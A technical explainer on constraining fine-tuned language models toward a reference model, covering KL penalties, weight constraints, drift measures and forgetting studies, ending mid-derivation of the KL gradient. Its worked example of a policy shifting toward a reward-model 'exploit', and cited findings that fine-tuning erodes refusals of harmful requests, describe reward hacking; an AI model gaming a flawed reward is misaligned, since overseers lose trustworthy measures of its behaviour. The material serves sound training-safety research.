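# Reward-based and structural constraints for keeping a trained model close to a reference

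## Why a trained model is held close to its starting point

Developers of AI assistants usually adapt an existing large language model to a new task instead of building a new one. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on the new task. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. All of the model's abilities depend on the same weights, so training for one task can change how the model behaves on others. To limit these side effects, developers use the model from before fine-tuning as a fixed reference and keep the new model close to it, either in what it writes or in its weights.

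Suppose a company has an assistant that converses well, translates between French and English, and refuses dangerous requests. The company wants it to solve harder mathematics problems without changing its other behavior. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once by reinforcement learning (RL), and then tested both resulting models on unrelated tasks. The scores are percentages.

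| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The model learned the mathematics with both methods, but SFT lowered its instruction-following score by more than a third. Some of the damage is probably due to the format of the model's answers. Its score of 2.3 on HaluEval is far below what random yes-or-no guesses would earn, which suggests that it had stopped giving answers that could be scored.

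Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 25 percentage points in two SFT models, but fell by an average of 3 points in models trained by RL with a penalty for moving away from the reference. On the largest set, of a thousand requests, however, their own 32-billion-parameter RL model went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent harmful answers, a rise well beyond sampling error. The two SFT models with the same starting point reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent on that set, but they had also trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

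*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a model can lose the ability to translate from one language into another while still translating in the reverse direction. It also found that small models fine-tuned on large datasets were the most vulnerable to forgetting.

Forgetting is not always this severe. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning, with less in larger models. For reasoning training, it reports SFT and RL together because their results were so similar. Forgetting also depends on the source of the SFT examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions written by one Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT, which belongs to a different model family, than in a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model even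 beat the RL models on a science test outside its training.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. When researchers view the model in training as this probability distribution, they call it a policy.

SFT raises the probability of fixed example answers. Huan and colleagues had a larger model write out worked solutions, discarded those with a wrong final answer, and trained on the rest. In RL, the model being trained writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL therefore works only with answers the model already sometimes produces, while the examples in SFT may look nothing like what the model would have written.

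Two RL algorithms are common in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and makes tokens more likely if the result was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. It also clips each update, so that moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value in the previous round brings no further gain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *OR Else* (2026) explains that GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

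Clipping limits how much a model changes from one round to the next, but many small changes can still take it far from its starting point. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, note that the original PPO compares the model with its previous version, while developers who train assistants almost always add a comparison with the initial SFT model.

Training responds only to the score, whatever the algorithm. The score, called the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, a quality that nobody can measure directly at scale, such as how helpful people would find an answer. In the mathematics case, the true reward might be sound reasoning that leads to the right number, and the proxy might be a program that checks only the final number and so gives full marks to a faulty argument that happens to reach it.

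### Two reasons to stay close

One reason is that a learned reward is reliable only near the data it was learned from. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of several texts and trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then trained the language model GPT-2 to score well on that reward model. At the start, all the texts came from the original GPT-2. As the trained model's output moves away from such texts, the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty for distance from the original model.

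To measure how much the shift matters, they also ran a version of the experiment in which they kept collecting human choices on the policy's latest output and retraining the reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71 per cent of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's texts. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful style, the extra data made no difference. How quickly a reward stops reflecting human preferences evidently depends on the task.

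The other reason is that skills outside the reward are easily lost. A mathematics score doesn't measure whether the assistant can still translate, so training on that score doesn't reward keeping the ability. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that after RL on customers' prompts, the models scored lower on several public tests, including translation and the reading-comprehension sets SQuADv2 and DROP.

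These scores fell even though the training already included a distance penalty. Strengthening the penalty reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the reading scores. Replay, which mixes text from the model's original training into the new training, worked better. The right amount of replay reversed the losses on both reading sets with little drop in reward, although the finished model still scored below GPT-3, its predecessor, on those sets and on translation.

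A constraint can therefore serve one purpose without serving the other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for their distance penalty: to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its output similar to what the reward model was trained on. Neither reason concerns skills on other prompts. Replaying old text, by contrast, gives the model practice in translation and reading, but doesn't protect it when a reward model overrates a bad answer.

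The balance between these reasons has shifted as developers have turned to rewards that a program can check. In *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert judges such rewards much less prone to overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents a distance penalty as the usual choice for reasoning models, but Lambert lists recent recipes without one, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. A good answer checker removes much of the worry about the reward for the company with the mathematics assistant, but the company still has to worry about conversation, translation and refusal.

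### KL divergence

The usual measure of distance between two models' outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over possible responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With P for the policy and Q for the reference model,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take one dangerous request and sort the responses into refusals and compliance. The reference refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After training, the policy refuses with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4. Then

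KL = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats.

If the two models agreed exactly, both logarithms would be zero and so would the total. Putting the reference first, and using its probabilities as the weights, changes the total in this example to 0.23 nats. Penalties in RL normally put the policy first, because training already samples responses from the policy, and the penalty can be averaged over them. Lambert, in *Regularization*, shows that SFT corresponds to the other order, because it minimises the divergence from the example data to the policy. This pushes the policy to give some probability to everything in the examples.

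With the policy first, the measure most heavily penalizes responses that the reference almost never gives. If the reference had complied only once in a thousand times, the same policy would be 2.1 nats away instead of 0.31. This is useful when the rare response is dangerous, but it also discourages a good new method of proof. Cha and Cho show that as the reference's probability for a desirable response approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit and can outweigh any reward for it.

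A KL penalty multiplies the divergence from the reference model by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward. DeepSeekMath used a β of 0.04, so a divergence of 0.31 nats would lower the reward by about 0.012 points. But in a run on mathematics problems alone, the change in refusal would not lower the reward, because training computes the divergence only on the prompts it uses, and the dangerous request is not among them.

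### Reward-based and structural constraints

Constraints can be reward-based or structural. A reward-based constraint adds a term to the reward or loss that penalises outputs unlike the reference's, or makes the reward more conservative. The KL penalty is the standard example; another method lowers the reward wherever several reward models disagree. A structural constraint limits how the weights can change. A developer can freeze most of them, confine the changes to certain directions (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with a pair of thin matrices), or restrict how far the weights move from their starting values.

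A constraint is classed as reward-based or structural by what it measures, regardless of where it sits in the code. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) adds a penalty to the loss for moving the weights, and the penalty is heavier for weights that matter more to earlier tasks. It is structural because it compares weights, not responses. The distinction is not sharp here, though, since Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) note in *RL's Razor* that the method can be read as an approximation to minimising KL divergence.

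A penalty on changes in activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between prompt and response, falls between reward-based and structural constraints. Like a KL penalty, it needs prompts to run on, but it can also penalize internal changes that don't affect the response.

An output penalty specifies the reference's own responses as the behaviour to keep, but only on the prompts where training computes the penalty. A weight constraint applies on every prompt, because the model uses the same weights for every response, but it doesn't specify what behaviour to keep.

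Cho and colleagues prove that the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's rate of safe answers exactly, provided that task success and safety are statistically independent in the reference model. However, the proof assumes that the training objective covers harmful requests, and mathematics training includes none. Their measurements are better evidence, but they do not isolate the effect of the penalty, which had a coefficient of only 0.001 in the 32-billion-parameter run.

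Evidence suggests that keeping a model close to its reference on the training prompts also protects its behaviour elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on old ones. A simple curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition task and 71 per cent in language models. Their models trained with RL forgot little even without a KL penalty, which the researchers attribute to RL's training on the model's own answers. The result is encouraging for the company but incomplete, since none of the language-model benchmarks tested refusal or translation. A developer who wants to protect those behaviours can also compute the penalty on refusal and translation prompts, but this requires deciding beforehand which behaviours matter.

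Weight constraints don't require such a list, but they also don't ensure that the right behaviour survives. Huan and colleagues observe that large weight changes may leave a model's output unchanged, while subtle ones can considerably alter its internal workings. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) found that, in models adapted to new languages, undoing the changes in the middle layers best restored reading comprehension but made translation worse. Weight constraints can also fail to preserve refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers used LoRA to fine-tune three assistant models on Dolly, a harmless collection of instructions, and all three became substantially more likely to answer harmful requests.

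### Three tests for a constraint

A model that isn't allowed to change keeps all its old behaviour but learns nothing, so retention means little without a measure of what the model learned. A fair comparison therefore measures how much old behaviour each method keeps at the same mathematics score. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings for both SFT and RL, then plotted the best old-task performance at each level of new-task performance. This gives a trade-off curve for each method, and one method beats another where its curve is higher.

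The methods also differ in how much compute and staff time they need. A KL penalty requires running the reference model, which is often the same size as the policy, to get its probabilities for every response the policy generates. Some structural constraints reduce the compute needed for training because most weights stay fixed. Nearly every method takes some staff time, because it has a setting that someone must tune.

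The constraints also differ in how easily a developer can notice a failure. If a weight limit is too tight, the mathematics score stops rising and the developer notices during the run. A KL penalty may keep the model close to the reference on mathematics prompts while the model becomes less likely to refuse dangerous requests. All the training metrics can look normal in that case, and the fault appears only when someone sends the model such a request.

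## Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Before choosing a constraint, a developer has to decide which behaviours training must preserve and how to check whether it has. Listing the behaviours comes first, because nearly every measure of drift uses a set of prompts and can only detect changes that appear on those prompts.

### Listing what to keep

Standard benchmarks alone can miss large changes in behaviour. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores on familiar tests of general knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4 and 0.7 per cent, while its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. A developer who ran only those two tests would have concluded that the model had forgotten nothing.

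The checklist covers what a model can do when prompted well (knowledge, reasoning, and handling rephrased or translated questions) and what it does by default (whether it answers or refuses, and how long and hedged its answers are). It also covers how reliably the model follows instructions (output formats, tools, long conversations and citations). For the company with the mathematics assistant, translation is an ability and refusal is a default behaviour, so testing one gives little information about the other.

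Thede and colleagues score each item as a relative change from the original model. They call a drop of 1 to 5 per cent minor, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 major, and anything larger catastrophic. These bands are only a convention, and a 4 per cent drop in refusals could matter far more to a company than a 15 per cent change in answer length.

Skills that a model acquired late seem to be the most fragile. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four assistant models on news-style and biomedical documents. Each skill's loss correlated with how much it had improved in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the models and 0.56 in the fourth. After training on the news documents, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from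 49.9 to 24.5 on hard mathematics problems and from 80.7 to 65.8 on instruction following, but lost only 1.4 points on a set of reasoning puzzles that post-training had barely improved. They didn't test refusal, but assistants learn much of that in post-training too, so it is probably among the most fragile skills.

### Choosing measures of drift

| Measure | What it compares | Prompts it needs |
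|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Output probabilities, averaged over the reference's responses | Any set the developer picks |
| Reverse KL | Output probabilities, averaged over the policy's responses | Any set the developer picks |
| Total variation | Output probabilities, as plain differences | Any set the developer picks |
| Activation distance | Internal vectors for the same text | Any set the developer picks |
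| Weight distance | The weights themselves | None |
| Fisher-weighted distance | The weights, scaled by their effect on the output | Those used to estimate the Fisher information |
| Held-out behaviour tests | Scores on tasks outside the training | The tests' own |

Forward KL takes the reference as its first argument and the policy as its second, and reverse KL swaps them. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6, forward KL was 0.23 nats and reverse KL was 0.31 nats. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In the example it is 0.3, the same as the fall in the refusal rate. The average of any score that runs from 0 to 1 can change by at most the total variation.

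KL divergence limits total variation through Pinsker's inequality, so it also limits how much a score can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a set of held-out prompts changes by at most √(2·KL), where KL is averaged over the same prompts. With a reverse KL of 0.31 nats, the limit is 0.79, well above the true change of 0.3. Above 0.5 nats, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any change in score.

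Long responses pass half a nat quickly because the divergence adds up over tokens. A model that drifts by 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats away after 500 tokens. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. The inequality still helps in choosing prompts, because a guarantee about refusal requires measuring KL on dangerous requests, not on mathematics problems. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the change in a score, so a model that rewords all its translations without making them worse can have a large KL and an unchanged score.

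**Activation distance** looks inside the model. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, feeds the same text to the model before and after training and compares the vectors, h, at a given layer:

relative drift = √( Σ‖h_after − h_before‖² / Σ‖h_before‖² ).

A vector that keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees has a relative drift of 100 per cent. The effect of this drift depends on its direction. If the output layer stays fixed, the change in the gap between two candidate tokens' scores depends only on the part of the drift that lies along the difference between their output vectors, so drift at right angles to that difference does not affect the choice between them.

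The choice of prompts also matters when measuring drift in activations. Wu trained a model on seven tasks in a row, either through a single LoRA adapter or by updating only a lookup table of vectors for short token sequences. On general mathematics prompts, the activations drifted by 97 per cent with LoRA and 26 per cent with the table, yet the model forgot earlier tasks about equally with both methods. The rank correlation between forgetting and drift on each earlier task's own inputs was 0.85 in this model and 0.71 in Llama-3-8B.

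Other internal measures compare the arrangement of the vectors instead of their positions. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the main directions in which a model's internal states vary when it repeats itself or flatters the user. SFT moved these directions substantially, while training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered those states or how strongly they affected its output. A geometric measure can therefore stay almost the same even though behaviour has changed.

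**Weight distance** is the easiest measure to compute because it needs no prompts, but number formats can distort it. Some researchers had reported that RL changes only a small part of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own models to rounding. Most training software uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller update. When they trained in the more precise 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer limited to a small part of the weights.

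*AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most single-step updates in Qwen3-8B were between a ten-millionth and a millionth, and that only 1.27 per cent of the weights that had moved in 32-bit format showed any change in bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the small updates still add up if the training software keeps a 32-bit master copy, but are permanently lost if training is purely in bfloat16.

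SFT and RL still differ after researchers account for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights were unchanged in bfloat16 after SFT, compared with 36 to 92 per cent after RL. This probably means that RL makes smaller updates, not that it protects a particular set of weights. To measure how far the weights moved, developers should compare the 32-bit copies.

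Held-out behaviour tests measure what the developer cares about, but they are noisy. If a model refuses 90 per cent of 500 dangerous requests, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a fall of one point could easily be due to chance. Rare failures are harder to detect. A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent.

### From weight changes to KL divergence

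For small changes, a formula relates the distance between two models' weights to the distance between their outputs. The same formula connects structural constraints to reward-based ones.

Start from the reference model's weights, θ, and change them by Δθ. When Δθ is zero, the models agree and the KL divergence is zero. KL is never negative, so zero is its minimum, and at a minimum the slope is also zero. The leading term that remains is the curvature:

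KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information, a matrix with a row and a column for each weight:

F = E[ ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ ],

where π(y|x) is the model's probability for response y to prompt x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the average runs over prompts and the reference's own responses. An entry on the diagonal is large if a small change in that weight strongly affects the probabilities of those responses. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give this derivation for forward KL, with an error that grows with the cube of the weight change. Reverse KL has the same leading term.

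Take a model with just two weights, a and b, and F = diag(100, 0.01). Moving a by 0.1 costs

½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats,

while moving b by 1 costs

½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats.

Weight b moved ten times as far but changed the output distribution only a hundredth as much. Plain weight distance would rank these changes in the wrong order. By contrast, a limit on ΔθᵀFΔθ is a structural constraint that approximates a KL penalty. Elastic weight consolidation uses a version of this constraint.

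The approximation breaks down when the change is large. Suppose that a single weight sets the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request. The Fisher information is then p(1 − p), where p is the reference's refusal rate, and we can compare the approximation with the exact divergences, in nats:

| Refusal rate, reference → policy | Approximation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.00051 | 0.00052 | 0.00054 |
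| 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 → 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.1 |

For the small change, the approximation is within about 5 per cent of the exact values. In the last row it is too low by a factor of 24 for forward KL and about 100 for reverse KL. F is tiny here because the reference refuses so reliably that a small change in the weight makes almost no difference. A constraint based on F would therefore allow a large change in this weight, even though such a change destroys the refusal. A Fisher-based measure can most underestimate changes to safety behaviours that are nearly certain in the reference.

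F also depends on the prompts. If a developer estimates it on mathematics problems, a weight that matters only for refusals seems safe to change. The full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights. If two weights have the same effect on the output, moving them by equal amounts in opposite directions changes nothing, but the diagonal version counts both moves as changes in behaviour.

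### Testing which measure predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested these measures against each other. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained one group of models with SFT and another with GRPO, on the same prompts. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer or action succeeded, and there was no KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

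RL raised the new-task score while the old scores stayed almost level. SFT reached similar new-task scores only by losing old skills, and the loss was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

To find out what drives the difference, they needed hundreds of training runs, so they built a small image task. They first trained a three-layer network on two tasks together, telling even handwritten digits from odd ones and recognising items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone. The network output a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so the task had many solutions. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. They ran about 500 versions of each training method, including one variant of RL with a KL penalty, and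 for each measure fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest stretch in any direction) | 0.58 |
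| Output probabilities, straight-line distance | 0.56 |
| Activation change, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted result is surprising because F was estimated on inputs from the old task, so the formula above should have approximated KL on exactly the behaviour that was meant to be kept. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

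Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in language models, an R² of 0.71, to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They don't report the other measures for language models, so the ranking in the table is based on one small network.

The image task also made it possible to go beyond correlation by calculating, for each image, which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions, then running SFT on those labels. This version of SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. In a similar check, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. The outputs a model learns to produce seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

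### Why training on a model's own answers helps

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 per cent of the time and by method B 10 per cent of the time, and fails the other 60 per cent. If training keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, the model will use A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. Its reverse KL from the reference is then −ln(0.4), or 0.92 nats. If the model instead learns from a textbook to always use B, it is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is 2.3 nats. If the textbook teaches a correct method that the reference uses only once in a thousand attempts, the reverse KL is 6.9 nats.

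Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the fully correct distribution that is closest in reverse KL. They also prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy, but only under assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

Training on answers sampled from the current policy is called on-policy training. RL differs from SFT in other ways too, such as learning from wrong answers, so four methods were compared on the chemistry task to separate these effects. Whether or not they used wrong answers, the two on-policy methods stayed closer to the reference and forgot less than the two methods trained on fixed answers.

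Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested them on the other tasks, as well as a mathematics benchmark and two safety sets. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the puzzle, SFT raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on the other tests by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points and its average score on the other tests by half a point.

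The GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a β of 0.05. Removing it left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm that also trains on on-policy data, produced less learning than GRPO but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases.

Generating new training answers periodically can be enough to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting. But when Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the training data, SFT on those answers matched ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. This is useful for developers who can't generate answers at every step.

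On-policy training can still cause forgetting. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues found that RL did so when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting in practice when they trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in a row. With GRPO and no KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3 per cent across the tasks just after learning each one, but 48.5 per cent at the end of the sequence.

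### Where KL fails to predict forgetting

The relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker outside the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their own smaller models. A Qwen model trained by SFT on its own general-knowledge answers lost 14 points on other tasks at a KL of 3 nats, while a Llama model trained by RL on the arithmetic puzzle lost nothing at 71 nats. Response length may explain part of this gap. Even so, a developer can't assume that a KL value that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

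Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL on their training documents and compared it with declines in instruction following and mathematics. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the skill. Each was calculated from only a handful of trained models, so they could be due to chance, but they don't support a general law linking KL to lost skills.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by studying a circuit, a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. The components they studied were attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They replaced the heads' activations with those from an altered chemistry question to find a small set of heads that was enough to change the answer. In the original model this set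 had 297 heads. After SFT on science questions, 52 per cent of them were still in the circuit, compared with 68 per cent after RL.

The RL model also kept more of its old skills, even though its forward KL from the original was larger than the SFT model's. This KL was measured on the old tasks, where in theory it is most likely to indicate lost skills. The result fits the mathematics, since KL only sets an upper limit on the damage and counts harmless rewording along with real losses.

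The study is weaker evidence that circuits are the better measure. It covers one small model, and the RL run started from the SFT model, so it compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. The circuit it examined was for chemistry questions, the new task, so the surviving heads don't show that the circuits behind the old skills were intact.

### Why a good predictor may be a poor penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training methods should explicitly aim for a small KL divergence from the original model. Adding a KL penalty on the training prompts is the obvious way to do this, but the results are mixed.

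Luo and colleagues added such a penalty to GRPO in models of three sizes. It reduced learning on new tasks every time and did not consistently improve final accuracy, though it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average from 48.5 to 52.2 per cent. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty with a β of 0.1 to fine-tuning on the news documents. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it prevented almost all of the loss in mathematics, but the score on questions about the news fell from 44.6 to 37.4. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3 to 64.9 with the penalty and to 68.1 without it.

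One reason is that KL and forgetting can rise together from a common cause. Training on unfamiliar answers pushes the model far from the reference on the new task and disturbs its other skills. A penalty reduces the distance but leaves the unfamiliar answers in the data. In on-policy RL, the distance is usually small already, so there is less forgetting for a penalty to prevent.

A penalty also can't distinguish useful drift from harmful drift. The assistant has to answer mathematics questions differently to solve harder problems, and the penalty discourages that change but not drift on dangerous requests, which the training doesn't include.

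Penalising a measure can make it less informative. A low KL on mathematics problems suggests that training changed the model very little, but if training penalised KL on those problems, the low value may only show that the optimiser kept KL low there. Finding out whether the penalty protected any other behaviour requires a separate check, such as measuring KL on translation and refusal prompts kept out of training.

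## Setting up a KL penalty

In RL without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, however rarely the reference model would write it. Adding a KL penalty makes the best policy a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. This policy has an exact formula, so a developer can see how the coefficient β affects it before training.

### The optimal policy

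For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for response y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

which is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, it uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

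r(y) − β [ ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into one constant, Z, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Lambert gets the same answer by rearranging the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Since KL is zero only when the two distributions agree, no other policy does as well as π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.70, a good answer with probability 0.29, and an exploit with probability 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 5, with the exploit scoring highest because of a flaw in the reward model. At β = 1, the three numerators are 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48. They add up to 2.97, so the exploit's share is about 50 per cent.

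| β | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Exploit | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.6 |

If only the good answer has value, the true reward is the probability in the third column. It peaks at 0.37 when β is about 1.75, and by β = 1 it is lower than before training, while the proxy reward rises throughout the table. The formula contains only rewards and reference probabilities, so it treats the exploit the same way as a brilliant proof that the reference rarely produces. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the trained model can exploit very large errors even when the KL is small.

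Under this formula, the odds between two responses change by a factor of exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β ), so responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds under the reference. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

On that scale, common values of β are weaker than they look. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the reference ever solves the problem, a penalty of this size hardly changes where training would eventually end, and mainly affects how far the policy moves in a limited number of steps. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or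 1.

### Choosing the reference model

Lambert notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned assistant, though developers sometimes use a checkpoint from earlier in RL.

A KL penalty preserves the reference's faults along with its strengths. If the company with the mathematics assistant runs SFT on worked solutions before RL, and SFT weakens the refusals, a penalty towards the SFT model can at best keep them from weakening further. A penalty towards the original assistant would pull the model back towards the old refusals, but also away from what SFT taught it about mathematics.

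How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how good the reference is. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that had already learned from recorded data. The penalty clearly reduced the early collapse in performance when the starting policy was good at its task, but made less difference when that policy was poor.

### Estimating the divergence

There are too many possible responses to compute the KL exactly, so training software estimates it from samples. The policy generates a response, and the software compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each token.

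There are three common estimators. With ρ = π₀/π for the sampled token,

k1 = −ln ρ, k2 = ½ (ln ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

In the earlier example, where the refusal rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and the reverse KL was 0.31 nats, treating the whole response as a single token gives these values:

| Estimator | If the policy refuses | If it complies | Average over the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
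| k1 | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| k2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| k3 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Both k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning their averages equal the true KL. But k3 varies much less and is never negative, so it gives a steadier reading on a training dashboard.

### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, not its value, and an estimator can get the value right and the gradient wrong. Changing the weights affects the KL in two ways, because it changes the estimate for each response and also how often the policy writes that response. The full gradient has a term for each:

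∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ln π ].

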